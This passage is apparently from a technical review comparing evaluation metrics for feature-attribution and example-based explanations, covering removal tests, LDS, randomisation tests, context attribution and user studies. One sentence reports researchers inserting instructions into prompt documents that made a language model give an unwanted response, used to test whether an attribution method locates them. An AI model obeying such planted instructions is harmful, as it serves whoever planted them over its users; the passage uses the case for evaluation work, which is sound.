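With both gradient-based methods, the usual practice of showing the most influential examples did far worse than random choice, as did showing the most helpful or most harmful ones. Adding coverage improved the score by only 2 or 3 dB. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the most influential examples are, on average, less relevant to the query than random ones. The least influential examples did surprisingly well, which they say is because removing those examples is least likely to change the prediction.

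Differences in gradient length are a simpler explanation for the low scores. If the query's gradient is (2, 1) and the only chosen example has the gradient (20, 10), the directions are identical. But a single weight must equal 1, so the squared error is 18² + 9² = 405 and the score is −19 dB. An example with a gradient near zero scores about 0 dB although it contributes almost nothing. If all gradients had the same length, no set could score below −6 dB, so averages near −22 dB show that the influential examples had much longer gradients than the queries, but not that the directions were wrong. Scaling every gradient to the same length first would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

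To validate selection relevance, Schoenegger and Roth trained the models for one step on each chosen set and compared the probability of the original output with its probability after a step on a random set. The rank correlation between selection relevance and this advantage was 0.09. It was 0.07 when they instead measured how far the model's whole predicted distribution moved. Among sets that scored above 0 dB, the correlations rose to 0.58 and 0.37. Selection relevance therefore partly predicts the effect of further training when it is above 0 dB, but the averages for LESS and DataInf all lie in the range where it predicts almost nothing.

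The good result for BM25 is better supported, since its top choices averaged well above 0 dB. However, the queries came from the same dataset as the training examples, so some of those choices may be near-copies of the query, and an exact copy would rebuild the gradient perfectly. Schoenegger and Roth stress that selection relevance doesn't measure whether an influence estimate is correct or an explanation is faithful. They tested no model above about 1 billion parameters. They also ran no user study, so it is unknown whether sets with higher scores help people understand a model better.

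## What goes wrong when one set of metrics is used for both kinds

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez believe that no single implementation of metrics can cover all the leading explanation methods. They argue that what makes a good explanation depends on context, which affects both the features an explanation uses and the form it takes. For an image classifier, they think it would be difficult to define metrics that cover LIME, which scores patches, older methods, which score single pixels, and MMD-critic, which shows whole images. A team choosing a method may still want to rank every candidate on the same metrics, because feature scores and examples both have removal tests, random controls and measures of simplicity.

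A ranking of patches can be compared with a ranking of pixels because it is also a ranking of pixels, with many ties. An evaluator can remove the top tenth of the image under either ranking and compare the model's outputs. Scores and examples are harder to compare, but the claim is still too strong as stated, because an evaluator can count the items in any explanation or time its computation.

The better objection is that the same formula can be applied to both kinds of explanation but measure something different on each. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's own metrics fit this objection, because the two researchers want simplicity, broadness and faithfulness from both kinds but use separate formulas for each kind.

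### Metrics with no meaning for one kind

Diversity is based on the distances between the examples in an explanation. A heatmap contains scores for pixels, and a pixel is not a complete input to the model, so there are no examples to compare. An evaluator could use the distances between the highlighted pixels instead, but that would measure how spread out the heatmap is. If a classifier recognises a bird by its beak, a faithful heatmap is compact and would score poorly. Non-representativeness can't be calculated for a heatmap either, because it requires the model's output for each item in the explanation, and the model can't classify a single pixel.

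Completeness, a test for feature attributions that requires the scores to add up to the model's output, can wrongly fail an example-based explanation. In the five-example model, the feature scores for the query are 3 and 1, which add up to the output of 4. The exact contributions of the five training examples are −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 0. These contributions are still correct, because leave-one-out contributions aren't meant to add up to the output.

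Data Shapley does divide it. With a minimum-norm fit, which outputs 0 when there are no training data, A gets 0.5, B gets 2.5, and C, D and E get 1/3 each, for a total of 4. Whether a method satisfies completeness therefore depends on how it defines importance, and some feature-attribution methods and some example-based methods satisfy it.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, similarly argue that a metric can reasonably evaluate a feature-attribution method only if the two have compatible goals. For example, they don't fault the gradient for failing to satisfy completeness, because it measures the effect of small changes. They leave example-based methods out of their study because a unified comparison beyond feature attribution can be difficult.

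An explanation can also get a perfect score on a metric that doesn't apply to it. Subhash and colleagues point out that robustness to changes in the input doesn't apply to explanations of a whole model. For example, six prototypes chosen once for the digit 4 stay the same whatever the input, so they would get a perfect robustness score. In a shared ranking, they would beat every heatmap that changes at all, without being better explanations.

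### One name for several quantities

The same metric name may refer to different quantities in papers on the two kinds of explanation. For integrated gradients, "completeness" concerns the sum of the attribution scores, while Monke and colleagues' "input completeness" concerns clusters of data and their prototypes. Shanklin and colleagues note that other papers use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

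The confusion also exists within feature attribution, where the metrics called sensitivity and non-sensitivity are not opposites. Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity measures how much the attribution scores change when the input changes, while Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's non-sensitivity counts the features that wrongly get a zero or non-zero score.

Simplicity is particularly hard to compare between the two kinds. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure it by counting non-zero scores for feature attributions and examples for example-based explanations. Monke and colleagues' compactness formula gives four prototypes a score of 0.79. It would give the news excerpt with 25 scored words only 0.15, although most people could read 25 words faster than four documents. Subhash and colleagues define this property by the mental effort an explanation requires, which neither count measures directly.

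Stability can mean that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, or when the model is retrained with a different random seed. Suppose two training runs produce equally accurate cat classifiers, but one relies on whiskers and the other on ears. Their feature scores should differ, because each set describes its own model. An influence score meant to describe the training procedure in general should be about the same after either run. A shared stability metric based on retraining would therefore penalise feature scores that correctly describe their models.

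### The problem of scale

Metrics that have a clear meaning for both kinds of explanation are the most misleading. In the five-example model, removing the top feature, x1, lowers the output for the query from 4 to 1. Removing the top training example, B, and refitting lowers it from 4 to 3. A metric based on the drop in output would give the feature explanation 3 and the example explanation 1, although both are exact.

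Now suppose the data contain ten copies each of A and B. Least squares still gives w = 3 and v = 1, so the model and its feature scores are the same as before. But removing one copy of B leaves ten targets of 2 and nine of 4, which average 56/19 = 2.947. The output falls by only 0.053. With m copies of each, it falls by 1/(2m − 1):

| Copies each of A and B | Drop without x1 (correct top feature) | Drop without x2 (wrong top feature) | Drop without one B (correct top example) |
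|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0.0005 |

With ten copies, a wrong feature explanation that puts x2 first scores nineteen times as high as a correct example explanation. A pooled ranking would therefore put both the right and the wrong feature explanations above the example explanation. Similarly, if a shared pass mark required an explanation to lower the output by at least 0.5, no single training example could pass.

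Removing equal shares of the features and the training data wouldn't solve this, because removing half of a photograph isn't comparable to removing half of a training set. The effect of removing half the training set depends on how much the examples repeat one another.

Error-based metrics favour example-based explanations instead. Suppose a feature method is nearly right, giving scores of 2.9 and 1.1 instead of 3 and 1. Its infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, is 0.01. An influence method that gives every training example a score of zero is uninformative. But with ten copies each of A and B, the true effects are so small that its mean squared error over all 23 examples is 0.0024, about a quarter of the feature method's error.

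Rank correlations don't depend on the units, but they can still be incomparable between the two kinds of explanation. With two features, the four possible feature sets give outputs of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The exact feature scores add up to the same values, so their correlation with the outputs is 1. The exact contributions of the original five training examples have an LDS of 0.84.

No other scores for the five examples could give an LDS of 1 either. The output is higher after training on A and any two of C, D and E than after training on C, D and E together, so A would need a higher score than any of those three. But the output is also higher after training on B and two of C, D and E than after training on A, B and one of C, D and E, so A would also need a lower score than any of the three. For neural networks, training noise lowers the highest possible LDS further, while an input-removal test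 on a fixed model has no such noise. A correlation of 0.84 may therefore be a poor result for a feature-attribution method but a good one for an example-based method.

A more reasonable adjustment compares each method with a random choice and the best possible choice of its own kind:

adjusted score = (drop for the method − average drop for a random choice) / (best drop − average drop for a random choice)

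In the original model, a random feature lowers the output by 2 on average, and the best one lowers it by 3. A random training example lowers it by 0 on average, and the best one lowers it by 1. After the adjustment, both exact explanations score 1. But an adjusted score of 0.5 still doesn't mean the same thing for both kinds, because choosing between two features is much easier than finding one influential example in a million. For large sets of examples, the evaluator usually can't find the best choice. The adjustment is useful for comparing methods of one kind across models, but it doesn't justify ranking the two kinds together.

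### What happens when the weights are random

The randomisation test seems easier to use for both kinds of explanation, because it only requires an explanation to change when random weights replace the trained ones. Hanawa and colleagues have already applied it to explanations that present similar examples. But influence scores from untrained networks can be informative, which complicates the test.

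Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, asked whether one could estimate influence without training a model. They computed scores from randomly initialised networks and used LDS to compare these scores with the results of real training. They tested logistic regression and a three-layer network on handwritten digits, and ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on photographs of cats and dogs.

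TRAK had the highest LDS, which was clearly above zero and improved with averaging over more random networks. The influence function and TracIn, which compares the gradients of the query and the training example, scored lower but still above zero. Representer point selection, which breaks a prediction down into similarities in the last layer, scored close to random, possibly because its formula assumes that training has finished.

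This result doesn't mean that TRAK's scores stay the same when the weights change. Two lists of scores can both predict retraining fairly well and still be quite different from each other. The five-example model shows how. Replace its weights of 3 and 1 with the random weights 0.5 and 2, and compute the influence function's estimates again:

| Weights | A | B | C, D and E (each) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
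| Trained (3, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Random (0.5, 2) | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.33 | 0.65 |

A's score changes sign, and the rank correlation between the two rows is only 0.25, so the method is highly sensitive to the weights. Yet the scores from random weights have an LDS of 0.65. They are useful because the targets of A and B are both above 0.5, with B's further above, and the gradients reflect this before training.

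The randomisation test for an influence method therefore has to compare its scores before and after randomisation, as it does for feature scores, but the result needs a different interpretation. A feature score describes one trained model, so a score that persists after the model loses everything it learned is usually suspicious. An influence score describes what training does with the data, and both the data and the network's design remain when the weights are random, so some similarity between the scores may be correct.

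The study also shows that zero is too low a standard for LDS, because a method can score well above it without using anything the model learned. Evaluators should therefore also run each method on an untrained network and report both scores. Zhang, Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison using GPT-2 and WikiText-2. TRAK's scores had an LDS of 0.182 when computed from GPT-2 before fine-tuning and 0.161 when computed afterwards. GPT-2 already had its pretrained weights, so this isn't a test of random weights, but it shows that fine-tuning didn't improve TRAK's LDS.

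Attribution scores can even be computed from a different network. For ResNet-9, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.324 using a network of the same design, 0.324 using a wider version, and 0.212 using a version with only 1.5% as many parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that LDS can't evaluate an explanation of one specific trained model. An input-removal test can evaluate such an explanation because it runs that model.

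Changing the labels is a clearer test for the five-example model. If A and B swap targets, least squares still gives w = 3 and v = 1, so all the feature scores must stay the same. But A's contribution must change from −1 to 1, and B's from 1 to −1, because B now has the lower target. One intervention can therefore test both kinds of explanation, provided the evaluator expects the feature scores to stay the same and the example contributions to change.

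### The case for a unified view

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the unified view of attribution, emphasize what the evaluations have in common. They also consider a third kind of attribution, which scores a model's internal components, such as neurons or layers. Researchers evaluate all three kinds by removing high-scoring items and measuring the effect, testing the explanations on a practical task, or asking people to judge them.

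The removal tests do have a common form. For a set S of items, the evaluator compares

output with everything − output without S

with the effect that the scores predict, which for additive scores is their sum over S. For features, "without" means replacing their values. For training examples it means retraining, and for components it usually means switching them off or changing their activations. COAR, a method for components, fits a linear function to results of this kind, as LIME and datamodels do.

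Shanklin and colleagues divide faithfulness metrics into comparisons, assessment and aggregation, and this division also fits LDS. The comparisons are random subsets of the training data, the assessment pairs the output for each subset with that subset's summed scores, and the aggregation is a rank correlation. This is very close to the faithfulness correlation for features. But Shanklin and colleagues' formula keeps the model fixed and changes the input. A data-removal test does the reverse, so the formula would subtract the query's output from itself and always give zero. They acknowledge that such tests need additional structure.

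The disagreement with Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez is therefore smaller than it appears, because one side emphasises the common form and the other the separate implementations, and both are right. Zhang and colleagues themselves list evaluation as an unsolved problem for all three kinds. Removal tests often require too much computation, practical tasks may not generalise, and human judgments can be biased and are hard to collect at scale.

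Feature attribution and data attribution have been described as complementary. If a model is biased, feature attribution can identify the pattern in the input, and data attribution can trace the training examples behind it. Ranking the two together would imply that they are competing answers to one question.

### Passages in a prompt

The best evidence that a metric for one kind of explanation can be used for the other comes from work on language models that answer questions using documents in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of those documents by its effect on the response. The method deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear function with few non-zero coefficients.

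Attributing a response to sentences in a prompt document is feature attribution, because the sentences are part of the input, even though the document resembles an example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues nevertheless evaluated it with LDS, a metric developed for training data. They ran the same model on prompts with random sentences removed, instead of retraining it on random subsets. They also measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they removed the top one, three or five sentences. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, for instance, the drop is ln 8, or about 2.08.

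On two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores with only 32 altered prompts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same two metrics as ContextCite. So the form of LDS works for features, but the scores can't be compared with those for training data, which include training noise.

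Tests with planted answers can also be used for both kinds of explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted instructions that made the model give an unwanted response, and their attribution method, ContextCite, ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time.

These metrics work poorly when a passage states something the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that correctly explains a command in a programming library. If the model already learned the command, deleting the explanation barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant passage would. LDS can't distinguish the two cases either, because it is also based on removing passages.

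Trinh and colleagues propose measuring accuracy instead of the probability of a response. They start with a model that hasn't been trained on the relevant facts and measure how much the whole context raises its accuracy. They then calculate the share of this gain that the top passages achieve alone, a version of sufficiency, and the share that the model loses without them, a version of comprehensiveness. If accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with all of it, 50% with the top passage alone and 55% without that passage, the shares are 0.5 and 0.25. Their score is the geometric mean of the two shares, about 0.35.

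Dividing by the gain can make the results erratic when the gain is small. On Llama 3 8B, removing the top passage chosen by a method called TracLLM eliminated 75% of the gain, but removing the top two eliminated only 38%. The second passage may have misled the model, or the difference may be noise.

A second metric compares the ranking of the passages before and after the model learns some of the facts through fine-tuning. The four methods tested on Llama 3 8B scored between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues' new dataset has six passages per question, and two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this measure. Without a random control, it is hard to say how much agreement these scores represent.

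Trinh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the methods are unfaithful when the prompt and the training data overlap. If deleting a passage doesn't change the answer, a score near zero correctly describes the effect of deleting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want this result, because it indicates that the model relied on what it learned in training. The score is wrong only as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer.

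Removing parts of the input isn't enough to show where a model's knowledge came from. Suppose a model answers correctly if a fact is in the prompt, the training data or both, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the fact is in both, the model still answers correctly after the passage stating it is deleted from the prompt, or after retraining without the documents that state it. The score falls to 0 only if both are done. Shapley values for the two sources would be ½ each.

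Scores for features and for training data can be ranked together if they are shares of the same total, measured in a single experiment. This requires the evaluator to remove features and training data in combination. Scores from separate tests aren't comparable in this way, and combined tests need retraining, which makes them impractical for most large models.

### Which parts carry over

Evaluations of feature-attribution and example-based explanations can share the form of a removal test, random controls and planted answers, but not raw scores, pass marks or rankings that pool results from separate tests. Random controls are important for both kinds. Wang and Wang found that removing random pixels lowered the performance of the image classifier VGG-16 faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, so either the method or the test was at fault.

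An accurate explanation of either kind can fail a test of plausibility. Wang and Wang changed a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top-left pixel added the same large amount to every class. Its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, and the scores read off its weights remained exact, but the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0%. Accurate example-based explanations can likewise fail the same-class test for similar examples.

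Subhash and colleagues' homogeneity checks whether a property such as faithfulness is equally good for different groups of people. It can be used with either kind of explanation as long as the underlying metric suits that kind.

| Metric | For feature scores | For examples | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Replace features and run the fixed model | For influence scores, remove or keep training examples and retrain | The form, but not the size of the change |
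| Infidelity | Compare predicted and actual effects of changing features | For influence scores, compare predicted and actual effects of retraining | The form, but errors shrink as single examples matter less |
| Faithfulness correlation, LDS | Use random sets of features or passages | Use random training subsets and several seeds | The form, but the highest possible score differs |
| Completeness of scores | Applies to integrated gradients and SHAP | Applies to Data Shapley, but not to leave-one-out effects | The formula, for methods that divide a total |
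| Complexity | Counts non-zero scores | Counts examples | Only the name |
| Non-representativeness | Undefined | Measures the model's loss on each example | Nothing |
| Diversity, coverage, MMD | Undefined | Compare whole examples | Nothing |
| Robustness to input noise | Measures changes in the scores | Measures changes in the chosen examples | The form, except for fixed prototypes |
| Stability across seeds | Scores may correctly change with the model | Influence scores should stay similar if they describe the training procedure | Only the name |
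| Random weights | Scores should usually change | Influence scores should change, but may remain partly similar | The procedure, but not the pass mark |
| Swapped labels that leave the model unchanged | Scores should stay the same | Influence scores should change | The procedure, with opposite expectations |
| Agreement with human expectations | Overlap with marked regions | Same class as the prediction | The form, as a test of plausibility only |
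| Homogeneity | Compares a metric across groups | Compares a metric across groups | The form, if the underlying metric is valid |
| Random control | Random features | Random training examples | The form, with a separate control for each kind |
| Planted answer | Trigger words, inserted instructions or hand-built networks | Invented facts or wrong labels in the training data | The form, but the planted cause must match the claim |

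## Comparing the two kinds through a shared task

To compare a heatmap with a set of training examples, an evaluator can ask people to do the same task with each and measure the same outcome, such as the share of correct answers. Raw metric scores don't allow this comparison. Three tasks suit both kinds of explanation: making a decision with the model's help, predicting what the model will do with a new input, and finding a known fault in the model.

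Doing well at each of the three jobs requires something different. A person may decide well by ignoring a bad model, but to predict that model well, they must also predict its mistakes.

### Designing the experiment

1. Choose the job, the outcome and the number of participants before collecting any data.
2. Use the same model and the same cases in every arm. Include cases that the model gets wrong, and report those separately.
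3. Assign people at random to an arm: no help, the prediction only, the prediction with feature scores, the prediction with examples, or the prediction with a sham explanation. Each kind needs its own sham, such as random highlights for feature scores and randomly chosen training examples for similar cases.
4. Give every arm the same training and the same reading time.
5. Compare each kind with the prediction-only arm and with its own sham, then compare the two kinds with each other.

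*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early study with most of these arms. Each arm had 80 crowd workers, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The model was a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight, and it classified 87% of the reviews correctly. The heatmaps shaded the ten words with the largest weights.

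| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The prediction-only arm is essential because it shows that the prediction alone accounts for half of the heatmap arm's 21-point gain over no help.

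People who saw similar reviews without a prediction spent an average of 14.4 minutes reading, compared with 8.3 minutes for those who saw the prediction and the accuracy statement. A time limit keeps one kind of explanation from scoring better only because people spent longer on the task, but it also puts examples at a disadvantage because they take longer to read. Running the study with and without the limit would show how much it affects the results.

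### The most an explanation could add

A small gain in accuracy can mean that the explanation was poor, that people used it badly or that there was little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reader, who knows how often each kind of case occurs and always makes the best choice on the information available. If u(a, s) is the payoff from action a when the truth is s, an ideal reader who sees V has an average payoff of

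R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]]

Let X be the full case, Z the explanation, H the decision that people make without the explanation, and ∅ no information about the individual case. The main measures are:

- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that information about individual cases can add.
- The independent value, R(Z) − R(∅), is what the explanation adds by itself.
- The potential complementary value, R(X) − R(H), is what remains to be gained beyond people's own decisions. The explanation directly supplies R(H and Z) − R(H) of this.
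- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average payoff when they get the explanation.

Suppose 100 hotel reviews differ only in whether they use the word "my" and whether they describe the hotel's location:

| Review contains | Deceptive | Genuine | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My" only | 28 | 3 | Deceptive |
| "My" and location | 7 | 12 | Genuine |
| Location only | 13 | 18 | Genuine |
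| Neither | 2 | 17 | Genuine |

Each correct answer scores 1. An ideal reader who sees the reviews gets 28 + 12 + 18 + 17 = 75 right, and one who sees nothing gets 50, so the theoretic value is 0.25. Suppose people without an explanation call a review deceptive whenever it leaves out the location, and get 60 right. The heatmap highlights "my", and the example method retrieves a known fake whenever the location is missing and a genuine review otherwise.

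| Information | Ideal accuracy from this alone | Ideal accuracy when combined with people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Similar review | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heatmap | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Full review | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The similar review has an independent value of 0.10, but it adds nothing to people's decisions because it relies on the same clue. The heatmap could add 0.15. If an experiment found that the heatmap raised people's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, its behavioural value would be 0.06, or 40% of the possible gain. The shortfall of 0.09 would come from how people used the heatmap, since it contained the information they needed.

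Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reader who has the full case and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. An explanation can help people only because they don't use all the information in the case on their own. The theoretic value is therefore the same for every explanation, and an evaluator can calculate it first to check that the task leaves room for improvement.

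One example is the decision whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and doing nothing scores 0.5. With data from chest X-rays, the theoretic value was about 0.12. Similar cases had a higher independent value than LIME or SHAP, but the values of all the explanations were far below 0.12. None added much to the baseline decisions either, although these came from a rule applied to radiology reports and not from doctors working on the task.

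### Why random heatmaps improved decisions

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the hotel-review study, which also had an arm with randomly highlighted words. They estimated how much each explanation added to the accuracy of people who already saw the prediction:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
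| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The main text of the reanalysis describes the heatmaps as LIME explanations, but Lai and Tan made them from the classifier's own weights, and the appendix describes the same procedure.

The real heatmaps and the similar reviews both contained useful information. Each had an independent value of 40% to 50% of the theoretic value and could directly supply 26% to 39% of the potential complementary value. These shares are approximate because Guo and colleagues grouped similar texts together to stop the ideal reader from memorising individual reviews. They warn that the ideal score is a strict upper limit only if participants also see the grouped version, but Lai and Tan's participants saw the full reviews.

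Random highlights tell people nothing about the model, so their gain of 0.07 needs another explanation. The likely one is that any highlighting made people follow the prediction more often. With two possible answers and a model that is right 87% of the time, someone who follows a share t of the predictions, without knowing which are correct, has an expected accuracy of

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t

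Participants followed 78.7% of the predictions with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. From these rates, the formula gives accuracies of 71.2% and 67.3%, both above the 61.9% for the prediction alone. The measured accuracy with real heatmaps was 72.5%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from participants following the model more often, even if they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

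Improved decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people understand the model. The gain from the real heatmap is 0.03 larger than the gain from the random heatmap, and the gain from the similar reviews is 0.01 larger. The first difference is probably not just noise, since Lai and Tan found that people followed the model significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones. The second is too small to interpret, and two randomly chosen reviews would have been a better control for the similar reviews than random highlights.

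The benefit of following the model also depends on its accuracy. If a model is right half the time, following it more often doesn't change people's accuracy, and if it is right less often than that, they do worse. In all five arms that Lai and Tan checked, participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was significant in only two, one of which used random heatmaps.

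Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study of sentiment in book and beer reviews, in which four ways of highlighting words changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Most highlights contained almost no information beyond what was already in people's own decisions. A small pilot measuring those decisions would have shown that the task was poorly suited to comparing explanations.

### Similar cases against feature scores

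Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the two kinds of explanation in a study where 26 participants thought aloud as they worked. Half judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed professions from short biographies. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). The prediction came with LIME scores for eight cases and with two similar training examples for each of the other eight. The researchers picked cases so that the model was right on only 10 of the 16.

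People shown LIME scores made no better decisions than they did unaided, and they were more likely to accept wrong predictions. With similar examples, people relied less on wrong predictions and did better than both the model alone and their own unaided decisions. They couldn't have done this by copying the nearest example's label, which was right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for professions.

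Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to intuition. Participants could form their own opinion of a case before looking at the examples, whereas in the biographies LIME's coloured highlights were on the text itself, and some people read only the coloured words. The examples also included the model's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see whether the model had been wrong about a similar case. Participants in the LIME arm had no such information. The study therefore can't show whether examples are better in themselves or whether people benefited from seeing the model's past mistakes. It also had no arm that showed participants only the prediction.

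A larger study two years later, Cau and Spano's (2025) *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, didn't find the same advantage. Its 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications after eight practice cases. One group had no AI help, and a second saw the model's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: three similar applications, SHAP scores, an if-then rule or three counterfactual applications.

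Cau and Spano expected feature scores to give the highest accuracy, and set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Feature scores raised the log-odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.34, enough to raise an accuracy of 50% to about 58%, but the p-value of 0.035 was above the threshold. Similar cases and rules had no measurable effect. A study with about 48 people per arm can easily miss a modest benefit, so these results don't prove that the explanations were useless. Everyone was also given the same eight loans in the main session, so other loans might give different results.

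Cau and Spano based their example arm on the earlier study but showed only the model's predictions for the similar cases, without the true outcomes, so participants couldn't see where the model had been wrong. This difference may explain the two studies' results. An experiment that shows the same examples with and without true outcomes would test this directly.

| | Lai and Tan | Chen and colleagues | Cau and Spano |
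|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Deceptive reviews | Income or profession | Loans |
| Model's accuracy on the cases shown | 87% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Similar cases came with | One of each true class | Prediction and true answer | Prediction only |
| Sham arm | Random heatmap | None | None |
| Result | Both kinds helped, as did the sham | Similar cases did better than LIME | No significant gain from either kind |

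The model's accuracy on the cases shown also affects the comparison. If the model is 87% accurate, following it ten percentage points more often raises people's accuracy by 7.4 points, but only by 2.5 points if the model is 62.5% accurate. So an explanation that merely encourages people to agree with the model will look much better in the first study than in the other two.

In the loan study, people followed wrong predictions more often than correct ones (77% versus 69%), partly because the model's confidence was high for two of its three mistakes. People averaged 52% accuracy over the eight loans, lower than if they had always followed the model.

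Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy, with an effect of 0.39 and a p-value of 0.015. In a later, unplanned analysis, their effect was 0.87, with an additional term of −0.84 when the prediction was correct. If wrong predictions were the reference case, as these terms suggest, the two terms nearly cancel for correct predictions, and counterfactuals would have helped mainly by making people reject wrong ones. Explanations should do this, but a new study would have to confirm the result.

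Earlier results also conflicted. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature scores at helping people rely on a model only when it was right. Cau and Spano cite their own earlier research on stock trading, where examples made people more likely to accept the model's confident mistakes. All three studies in the table used simple models, a linear classifier and random forests, so they also provide little evidence about explanations of large language models.

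### Predicting the model and finding a planted fault

Trusting a good model more can improve people's decisions, but it doesn't help them predict the model's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues used prediction to test six feature-attribution methods with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with more images. Heatmaps appeared only during the learning phase, because one shown during the test could reveal the answer.

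One model had a known fault: it separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The other tasks were a leaf classification that is hard for non-experts, and a set of everyday photographs, half of which the model got wrong. The sham was a map of the regions that stand out to the eye, whatever the model uses. The table shows accuracy divided by that of people who learned without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit:

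| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 61.6% to 82.5%, but no method helped with the everyday photographs. The sham didn't help much on any task, unlike the random heatmaps in the hotel-review study. This supports the view that those heatmaps helped by making people agree with the model more often.

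Colin and colleagues tested only feature attribution, but their design could also test example-based explanations. The group without heatmaps already learns from images and the model's answers, which is a simple form of example-based explanation. An algorithm that selects prototypes or influential images could choose the five images people study. The fair comparison is between five images chosen by the algorithm, five random images, and the same five random images with heatmaps.

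Testing whether people can find the fault takes a slightly different task. For the husky model, a heatmap would highlight the snow, while an example method would return photographs with snow in them. Participants shown either kind of explanation should answer the same question, such as which of several listed cues the model relies on. Some participants should get a model without the fault, since people may report a problem whenever they see something odd. If 80% report a fault in the faulty model and 60% report one in the sound model, the explanation separates the two models less well than one with rates of 70% and 20%.

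Guo and colleagues set up a similar test with two text models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. The explanations listed recognisable patterns in the model's internal activity. Showing one or two patterns didn't improve detection, but showing five raised accuracy by 0.04. A language model stood in for the human auditors, so the result isn't reliable evidence about people.

### Whether metrics agree with users

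Evaluators would like a metric that predicts the results of user studies, which are expensive. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness metrics they examined predicted when heatmaps would be useful. An accurate explanation can fail to help users because it is too complicated to learn from or because it describes something the task doesn't require.

Metrics for counterfactuals have a similar problem. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected ratings from 167 people for 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants rated each one for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers then compared the ratings with seven metrics, such as the number of changed features and the distance from real training examples.

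Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. This metric measures how much closer a counterfactual is to its new class than to any other. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. Results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant.

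Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the metrics with five kinds of predictive model. Even the best kind did worse, on average, than always predicting the mean rating.

With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so moderate agreement remains possible. The direction of the correlations is also uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the rating scale, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it before the analysis.

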